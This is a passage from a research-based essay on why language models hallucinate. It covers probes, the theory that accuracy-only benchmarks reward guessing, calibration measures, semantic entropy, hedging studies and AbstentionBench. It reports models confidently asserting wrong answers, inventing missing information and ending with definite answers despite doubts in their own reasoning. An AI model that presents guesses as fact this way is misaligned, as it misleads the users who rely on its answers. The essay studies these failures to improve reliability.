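A probe of this kind may detect that the model is recalling something, whether or not what it recalls is true. In *No Answer Needed*, one of the highest-scoring wrong answers gave the birth year of A. A. Milne, a famous author, as 1892 instead of 1882.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by dividing errors into two groups. If a model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, the answer has little to do with her name. If it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is using a real association between the man and the city, but not one that answers where he was born. To separate the groups, the researchers blocked attention from the name to the rest of the text. They called an error associated if this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average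 correct answer.

For Llama 3 8B, a probe on the last token separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. The probability the model assigned to its answer was less reliable, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.49 respectively. When trained to decline, the model refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated errors when it was trained on that type.

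This is the most serious objection to saying that models know what they don't know, although it concerns a minority of errors. Only 1,406 of Llama's 8,787 errors were associated. Even for the most popular subjects, 14% of all answers were associated errors, while 34% were unassociated errors. But people ask about popular subjects more often, and the probe has much less signal to detect in a wrong answer about Obama than in one about Brenda Johnston.

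The trouble probably comes from particular associations rather than fame itself. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists and found fewer errors when at least one of them was very famous. For one DeepSeek setting, the error rate fell from 38% to 28%. The study attributes the errors to links between a person and an institution, award or field that override what the question asks. Karpathy's link with deep learning would be an example. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained a small model on artificial data to create misleading links. When the links were strong, every detector it tested, including linear probes, had low precision.

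Other objections concern what probes measure. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) had models write conclusions from premises and predicted which would be correct. Simple features of the written answer, such as its length and completeness, matched or beat the probes, because these models often failed by writing fragments. Before the answer began, the number of premises and other simple signs of difficulty predicted correctness on new material better than any probe. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes built on one model also detected invented names in text by other models. That is useful for checking text, but a signal that works on another model's writing can't purely reflect the writer's own knowledge. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that all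 the detectors it analysed performed close to chance on unfamiliar kinds of data.

Despite these results, I think the probe did transfer successfully from trivia to cities and birth years, where it read only the question and beat a classifier that read the same words. The results do suggest that the transfer holds among short factual questions and shouldn't be expected much beyond them. Even a good probe doesn't show that the model itself uses what the probe reads. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) calls the evidence for a causal link thin, since researchers usually test detection and correction separately, and often on different models.

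### Familiar parts and a missing whole

Models can sometimes register that a combination of familiar parts is unfamiliar. "Turquoise" and "submarine" are both common words, but the "unknown" feature activated when they were combined as the title of a Beatles song. It may seem odd, then, that "seahorse emoji" doesn't activate the same feature.

One likely reason a model doesn't notice that the seahorse emoji is missing is that "seahorse emoji" reads as an ordinary description. People constantly put a noun in front of "emoji", and most animals they choose do have one. A model also meets harmless new combinations all the time, such as a wooden teapot shaped like a lighthouse, and it would be a poor assistant if it doubted each of them. Knowing a great deal about seahorses and emojis doesn't tell it whether a seahorse emoji exists, just as knowing who Karpathy is did not supply the title of one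 of his papers. If the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku works the same way here, the two familiar parts could suppress the default refusal. That is an inference from questions about people, and an experiment on missing emojis would have to confirm it.

A more sensitive familiarity signal might not help either, because so many people claim to remember the emoji that the whole phrase may be familiar to the model.

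## Why training favours a guess over "I don't know"

A model can detect that a name is unfamiliar and still answer a question about it. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training encourages this. They say pretraining makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Developers then compare the finished models on tests where a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" earns nothing.

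### From writing statements to classifying them

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only copies sentences from an error-free training text. But pretraining trains a model to match the probabilities of text in general, including true sentences missing from the training text, and neither of these models does that. The theorem is about models that do it reasonably well.

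The proof compares writing with an easier task that the researchers call Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels statements as valid or not. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the same source as the training text. The other half are plausible errors, picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier: it accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem then states

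err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own output that is false, errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of test statements it misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration.

Suppose a model must give the birthday of someone who never appears in its training text, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so errᵢᵢᵥ is 0.5. With one valid date, 364 errors and a δ of zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's real error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

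The term δ is the gap between how often the model's own statements pass the threshold and how often real text does. In the birthday example neither ever passes, so δ is zero. The researchers show that δ should be small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling those probabilities.

The bound is useless for yes/no questions because they have only one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is at least 1. A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions with one right answer and no option to abstain, which could include "Is there a seahorse emoji?" But all these theorems assume that the training text has no errors. If models learned about the emoji from people who falsely remember it, the cause is simpler, and the researchers list it separately as "garbage in, garbage out".

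### Facts that appear only once

Turning the birthday example into a general error rate requires knowing how often a model is asked for a birthday that was not in its training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a bound for such "arbitrary" facts, and the 2025 paper extends it to questions and abstentions.

The estimate comes from Alan Turing. Suppose a body of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. Turing's method takes the share of items seen exactly once, here 20%, as the chance that the next item will be new. So about one in five further mentions should be of someone whose birthday the text has not given. A model that imitates the text will give dates for these people too, and almost all of them will be wrong. Its hallucination rate on birthdays should therefore be at least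 about 20%.

In the proof, the ideal learner memorises every birthday it has seen, even once, and makes all its errors on people it has never seen. The proof uses once-seen facts only to estimate how many others are missing from the training data, so it does not imply that models get once-seen facts wrong.

The full result also has a correction for the size of the sample. With probability of at least 99%,

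err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the once-seen share and N is the number of training examples. Take birthdays with an sr of 20% and a δ of zero. With 100 million examples the guaranteed error rate is 18.0%, and with one million it is only 7.7%. With the 1,000 mentions above, the correction exceeds 100% and the formula guarantees nothing.

The facts must also be arbitrary, so that no pattern helps to predict one from the others. Birthdays fit this well. Capital cities appear so often in training text that the once-seen share (sr) is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles fit the theory less well, since authors and publishers repeat them in many places and yet models are notorious for inventing them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the argument, Kalai,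 Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that neural networks simply store titles less reliably than databases do. That may well be true of the paper that Claude wrongly credited to Karpathy. It also means that the once-seen share gives only a minimum error rate, and real rates can be much higher. The same article reports that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relationship.

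### Does the bound apply to a model that may abstain?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that hallucination is not inevitable, contrary to what other writers have concluded. Its counterexample is a program that has a database of answers and a calculator, and never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" to everything else.

The theorem allows for such a program through δ. Suppose the training text always gives a date when someone asks for a birthday, but the model always answers "I don't know". That answer has a probability of 1 in the model and 0 in the text, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. A model can escape the bound only by departing from the probabilities of its training text, which pretraining penalises but later training can reward.

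Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text does not solve the problem. Suppose people in the text answer 70% of birthday questions with a date and the other 30% with "I don't know". If asked about someone who isn't in the text, a well-calibrated model would still invent a date about 70% of the time. It would have learned how often people say they don't know, but that frequency doesn't indicate which facts the model itself lacks.

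So the bound does cover pretrained models that sometimes abstain, but it puts no floor under the errors of a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues go further and say that an assistant which doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this technical sense. (The next section looks at how well the confidence of actual models matches their accuracy.)

### What the tests reward

Later training can teach a model to abstain, as it evidently taught Claude 3.5 Haiku to do for unfamiliar names. The researchers say assistants still guess because of the way developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Since any chance above zero is better than abstaining, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits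 what it doesn't know.

The researchers reviewed ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Nine grade answers as strictly right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade chat replies on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with some hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

Figures from Kalai and colleagues for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how this affects a ranking.

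| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy o4-mini wins, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it is less certain that the scoring makes models guess. Benchmarks affect a model through developers, who choose data and methods that raise its score. Kalai and colleagues say that this happens throughout development, but they don't measure how much guessing it causes. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the original work as "entirely theoretical". GPT-5-mini doesn't fit the explanation well, because OpenAI released it even though it declines most of these questions, which lowers its accuracy.

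The incentive to guess should be stronger where training itself uses right-or-wrong grading, as reasoning training often does. A lucky guess then makes similar guesses more likely, while "I don't know" gets no reward.

### Confidence targets

The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

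p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. Answering at 60% confidence then yields 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain, while at 80% it yields 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, which doesn't fit its own formula. The 2026 version has 3.)

| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
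|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.9 | −2.8 | −8.5 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT exam once had them. The researchers add two proposals. The first is to state the penalty in the prompt, because how cautious a model should be depends on the size of the penalty. The second is to build the penalty into the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench for programming, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence beside all the others that reward guessing.

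### Tests of the proposal

Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on four frontier models with the SimpleQA questions. They wanted to know which scoring system would encourage a developer to adopt a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Each cell below gives the average score without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy only | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
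|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who cares about accuracy would leave it out. When wrong answers are penalised, it raises every model's score whether or not the prompt states the penalty, so the experiment is better evidence for penalties than for stating them. Stating the penalty did help the models without the safeguard, most of all Grok 4, whose score rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

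The models also abstained more often as the stated target rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have scored higher.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found even less adjustment. The models it tested kept answering as the stated penalty rose, and their scores on two hard benchmarks, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, became strongly negative. Telling the models to consider their own uncertainty made almost no difference. When the researchers applied the abstention rule for the models, using the confidence each had stated, scores on Humanity's Last Exam improved. So at least some models could usefully estimate their chances of being right but failed to act on the estimate.

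The wording of the prompt may matter more than the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several earlier tests. In one, an instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. In another, frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew but still didn't maximise their score. They made better choices about when to answer when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

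None of this refutes the claim about incentives, since these models had mostly trained under other scoring rules. A fairer test would train a model with stated penalties, and the early results that the same review describes are mixed. In one study the model's decisions remained insensitive to the target in the prompt. In another, a single model trained on varying penalties responded weakly, but separate models, each trained for one penalty, did well when the penalty was high. (A later section covers such training.)

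A scoring rule also can't supply a probability that the model lacks. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about a very similar rule. The difficulty is greatest when no right answer exists. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed. The scoring offers 4 points for a right answer and, in one version, deducts 1 for a wrong one. Abstaining is always best. But a model that mistakenly gives a remaining option a 25% chance of being right expects to gain a quarter of a point by choosing it, so it would answer wrongly even if it followed the rule perfectly. A model that is sure there is a seahorse emoji would likewise pass any confidence target.

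Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something, so a model could do well on the new tests and still misjudge how much an error matters in an ordinary conversation. The scheme also has no separate score for a hedged answer such as "Probably March", which has to count as right, wrong or an abstention, although it may be the most useful reply.

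### Why a guess is not yet a loop

A model that followed the incentives of right-or-wrong grading would give its most probable answer and stop. Retracting that answer could help only if another had become more probable, and then one correction would be enough. This grading does not favour ten retractions in a row or a return to an answer the model has already rejected.

The pretraining theorem doesn't predict retractions either. It counts a whole reply as one error if any part is false, so a false "It opened in March" and a long reply that switches between March and October are equally wrong. The researchers deliberately left out the fact that models write one token at a time, because their bound holds without it. But retractions depend on that fact, since the model is responding to a month or a fish it has already written.

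## How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and how it hedges

Telling a model to answer only when it is more than 75% confident works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 75% confidence are right about three times in four. Researchers check the calibration of a model's internal probabilities, and they can also check the confidence expressed in its wording.

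### Calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into groups of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ/N) · |accᵢ − confᵢ|

For group i, nᵢ is the number of answers, accᵢ is their accuracy and confᵢ is their average confidence. Suppose a model's answers to 100 questions fall into three groups by confidence.

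| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 40% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 10 points | 2.0 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 12.5 percentage points. The model's average confidence is 76.5% and its overall accuracy is 68%, a difference of 8.5 points. The ECE is larger because the model is underconfident in its lowest group, and the formula adds the size of that gap to the others instead of subtracting it. The ECE therefore depends on the choice of groups. Liu, Yona and colleagues, whose work on hedging comes up below, use groups 10 points wide.

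A confidence score with a low ECE may still not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the same model reported 68% for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its 68 right answers would have the same score as its 32 wrong ones. The ability to tell them apart is called discrimination, and AUROC measures it. The AUROC is 0.65 in the example, but it would be 0.5 for the flat 68%, which is no better than guessing. Calibration is enough to estimate how many answers in a large batch are wrong, but deciding which ones to withhold requires discrimination.

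### Four measures of confidence

Both calculations need a confidence value for each answer, which researchers get in four ways. The table applies each method to the model that says the Harrowmere Bridge opened in March. The last three values are invented.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Confidence in "March" |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote | 66.5% |
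| P(True) | Show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "true" | 55% |
| Stated percentage | Ask the model for a number | 90% |
| Agreement | Ask 20 times and count the replies that do not contradict "March" | 13 of 20, or 65% |

Token probabilities require no extra computation, but they mix confidence in a fact with confidence in the wording. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, so ten tokens at 90% each give 35% and twenty give 12%, even if the additional ten are only a polite introduction. Researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, which works out to 90% per token in both cases. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) also do this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, though they admit that the method has little theoretical justification.

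Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. For open questions, the model first proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true. Its judgement improved when it could look at several of its own attempts. The team also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there.

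Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage is the easiest way for a user to measure it, because this requires no access to the model's probabilities. However, the model generates the percentage like any other text, so "90%" need not match the probability it assigns to its answer. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) cite earlier findings that stated percentages cluster in narrow ranges, and conflicting results on whether they are better than token probabilities.

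Researchers can estimate a model's confidence by sampling several answers and checking how often they agree, treating variation as a sign of doubt. Herbold and Lemmerich point out that the resulting estimate depends on what the researcher holds fixed. Repeating one prompt doesn't show how the answers would change if the prompt were phrased differently, and the person or model judging whether two answers agree can also make mistakes.

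A model's answer to a question can conflict with what it says about whether it knows the answer. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite when asked which coal is brown and fibrous, but said it didn't know when the prompt began by asking whether it knew. In another example, a model said it didn't know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. These are single examples, but they show why a model's claim to know a fact is weak evidence that it will answer correctly.

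### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues developed the best-known method for scoring how much a model's answers agree, regardless of wording. They wanted to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The method has four steps.

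1. Sample several answers to the same question at a temperature of 1. The main tests used ten. One further answer, sampled at 0.1, stands for the model's best answer, and the researchers grade that one.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges. A new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing group, and it starts a new group if it matches none.
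3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescale the totals so that they sum to one. A "discrete" version uses each group's share of the answers instead, so it works for models that don't reveal their probabilities.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, where P(c) is the probability of group c:

SE = −Σ P(c) · ln P(c)

Suppose six of ten answers give March as the month the bridge opened, three give June and one gives October. The discrete semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90. If all ten answers named Edinburgh as the capital of Scotland in different wordings, they would form one group and the semantic entropy would be zero. Entropy calculated from exact wordings would instead be ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers, even though all ten mean the same thing.

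The researchers tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions and six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in today's much larger models.

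They also adapted the method to longer texts. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people, extracted 150 factual claims, and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they treated a claim as doubtful if the answers had high entropy. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

The grouping step can cause false alarms. When a model gave the launch of BSkyB's digital service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. A more serious problem is that the method misses errors that never vary. The unanimous "yes" in Vogel's seahorse tests, for example, has a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues do not aim to detect such errors, but these errors still count in the test results, and the high AUROC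 suggests that many of those models' errors were arbitrary.

### Confidence in current models

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that post-training had worsened the model's calibration. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, cite it as part of growing evidence that pretrained models represent their uncertainty well and that later training makes them worse at it. They attribute this partly to standard post-training methods, which concentrate probability on the most favoured answer. This fits the theory in the previous section that pretraining penalises poor calibration but later stages reward other things.

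For factual questions, a simple check is to count wrong answers and abstentions separately. We can do this with the SimpleQA scores that Kalai and colleagues published for four models of 2025, assuming that the plain accuracy and the score with an unstated penalty of 1 are based on the same replies. The share of wrong answers is then the plain accuracy minus the penalized score.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answers |
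|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 55% |

Gemini 3 Pro did best because it answered more questions correctly, and it almost never abstained. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions, but 45% of the answers it gave were wrong, so it evidently attempted many questions it could not answer correctly.

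Kalai and colleagues tried a very simple agreement check on these models: abstaining when two answers disagree. It reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to 9% of all questions, but also lowered its accuracy by 10 points. It removed about two thirds of Grok 4's errors, but also more than a quarter of its right answers. The check helped Claude Opus 4.5 least, removing only a third of its errors. Errors that remain after two attempts are presumably more consistent, so further samples would remove fewer of them.

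Yona, Geva and Matias use "utility tax" to mean the right answers lost when a model discards low-confidence answers to reduce its errors. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence score has an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% means discarding 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is about 28%, and it falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95. In the published results they reviewed, most AUROCs for realistic factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

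They conclude that most progress on factual questions has come from models storing more facts, and conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to separate all their errors from their knowledge. The first claim fits the figures for Gemini 3 Pro. The second is harder to establish, because the published AUROCs measure particular methods, many tested on older models, and a better method might separate the two more fully. They discuss this objection but doubt that one signal for truth could cover every obscure fact.

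### What a useful hedge looks like

Even if a model can't distinguish its errors from its knowledge well enough to abstain, it can still mark some answers as doubtful. Yona, Geva and Matias propose using the word "hallucination" only for confident errors. Under their definition, a wrong answer with a suitable hedge counts as a hypothesis for the reader to check.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It has a firm basis for 60, of which 95% are right, and a weak basis for 40, of which 25% are right. In total, 67 answers are right.

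| How it words the answers | Plain statements that are right | Hedged statements that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts all 100 | 67% | None to count |
| Hedges all 100 | None to count | 67% |
| Hedges only the weak 40 | 95% | 25% |

If the model asserts every answer, it presents 33 errors as fact. Putting "probably" before every answer would be well calibrated, since about two thirds are right, but the reader still wouldn't know which ones to check. A general warning that a chatbot can make mistakes has the same problem. A hedge is informative only if the model leaves it off the answers it has good reason to give.

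### Do hedges follow confidence?

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, made this measurable. They gave each claim two scores between 0 and 1. Decisiveness (dec) is the probability that a reader would give the claim from its wording alone. Confidence (conf) is the share of 20 further answers that do not contradict it. A reply with n claims then has a faithfulness of

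F = 1 − (1/n) · Σ |decᵢ − confᵢ|

For instance, a reply might state plainly that Barack Obama is an American politician and add "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". Suppose the first claim has a decisiveness and a confidence of 1, while the second has a decisiveness of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9. The reply's faithfulness is 1 − (0 + 0.3)/2, or 0.85. The score does not depend on whether 1961 is correct. The reply loses points because it hedges more than the model's confidence warrants, and it would also lose points for hedging too little.

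Google's Gemini Ultra judged decisiveness and contradictions. Its decisiveness scores broadly agreed with a survey of how people interpret hedging phrases, and its confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

The study tested five GPT and Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of them hedged, even when their answers varied a great deal between samples. When instructed to express uncertainty, the models hedged some answers, but their hedging was only weakly related to their confidence. They sometimes hedged answers that they gave consistently and asserted answers that changed from sample to sample.

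To compare models, the researchers averaged faithfulness so that every level of confidence counted equally. Most scores were between 0.5 and 0.6, and the highest was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra with an instruction to hedge. The paper treats 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. That is correct for a model that never hedges, because its decisiveness is always 1 and its score equals its average confidence, which is 0.5 under this weighting. But a model that worded every claim as a 50% guess would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, higher than any model in the study. A higher score may therefore mean only that a model hedges more often, so the correlation between hedging and confidence is more informative.

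The same caution applies to the larger study by Liu and colleagues, which covered 16 models and ten datasets. Without instructions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, they ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. The correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence was statistically significant for only two of the 16 models, which suggests that the prompts mostly added hedges without directing them to the right claims. (This correlation compares averages for whole datasets, so it can't show how well individual hedges were placed.)

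Two methods designed to improve calibration against the facts made GPT-4o-mini's hedging worse on one dataset, lowering its hedging score from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. A model can have a usable confidence score and still write replies that don't reflect it.

Models might use hedges consistently but differently from people. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was about 90%, a reader could learn what the word meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence by agreement across samples, and for each phrase they averaged the confidence of all the sentences that contained it. They then checked whether this average predicted the confidence of new sentences with the same phrase.

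The predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 within one dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A reader who learned from trivia questions how a model's confidence translates into accuracy could not rely on that for science questions.

The phrases also differed little in average confidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the spread of these averages within a dataset was only 8% of their mean. If the mean were 80%, typical phrases would be about six points above or below it, so "possibly" and "very likely" might indicate almost the same confidence. Larger models used each phrase more consistently but distinguished less between phrases.

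Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of that similarity came from the contrast between hedged and plain sentences. The researchers had counted plain sentences as one more "phrase". When they left these out, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, knowing that a sentence is hedged is somewhat informative, but knowing which hedge it uses adds much less.

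All three studies treat agreement across samples as the model's internal confidence. By that standard, the unhedged "yes" to the seahorse question is faithful, because the models gave it every time. Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix. The loops that follow seem less faithful, because a reply that presents a unicorn as the "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER" after rejecting several other animals uses very confident wording for a choice that keeps changing.

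The strength of a hedge doesn't show why the model is unsure. "I don't recall when the bridge opened" and "it depends which bridge you mean" may reflect the same level of confidence, but they call for different responses from the reader. A model could also learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name. This would look like self-knowledge on many tests, even though the hedging wouldn't depend on the model's confidence in the particular answer.

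### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the broadest test of whether models decline to answer when they should. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and sorts them into six situations. The examples below are invented, except the one about the dog.

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | "How many people will cross the bridge in 2090?" |
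| False premise | "In which month did the bridge open?", about a bridge that nobody built |
| Stale information | "How many people crossed the bridge last week?" |
| Subjective | "Which bridge is the most beautiful?" |
| Missing context | "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" |
| Unclear intent | "When did the bridge open?", with no sign of which bridge |

Only the stale questions are clearly about facts that exist but that the model never learned. The dog question omits the dog's weight, which training could not supply. AbstentionBench therefore mostly measures whether a model notices a problem with the question, which is a different skill from noticing a gap in its own knowledge.

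The researchers counted a reply as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, so a caveat or a request for details was enough. A small language model classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored almost the same on average. Models that were more accurate on answerable questions did not reliably abstain better, and on questions whose answers had changed since training, they abstained less.

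One study compared versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each training stage, to see how each stage affected abstention (declining to answer). Instruction tuning and preference training improved abstention in most situations, but not when context was missing. The last stage, which rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, reduced abstention.

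The researchers then compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from, pairing DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and the drop included mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made them more accurate. The researchers had made some of these questions by deleting necessary information from ordinary problems. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then solved the problem.

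When the team cut off s1.1's chain of thought at different points between 512 and 4,096 tokens, longer chains raised its accuracy on answerable problems but did not improve abstention, which stayed level on one set of mathematical questions and fell on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

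The chains of thought expressed more uncertainty than the final answers. A model could write that a necessary quantity was missing and still end with a definite number. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models registered internally that a problem had no solution but did not abstain. But some of the doubt in these chains may be habit. The developers of s1.1 trained it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. When the AbstentionBench team included the chains in the grading, the models also appeared to abstain on more of the questions that had answers.

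AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and its direct comparison covers only two reasoning models. Reasoning training doesn't have to make a model less likely to abstain. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are both reasoning models, but on SimpleQA o4-mini almost never abstained and GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions. The difference probably depends on whether training rewards a model for stopping when its reasoning hasn't produced an answer.

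## Why models withdraw right answers and miss wrong ones

When a language model revises an answer it has already given, the new answer may be worse. How much to trust a revision depends on what prompted it.

| Situation | Example | New information |
|---|---|---|
| Request to check | "Please review your answer for mistakes." | None |
| Challenge from the user | "Are you sure?" or "I think it was June." | At most a hint that the answer is wrong, or a rival answer |
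| Correction within a reply | "It opened in March. No, June." | None from outside |

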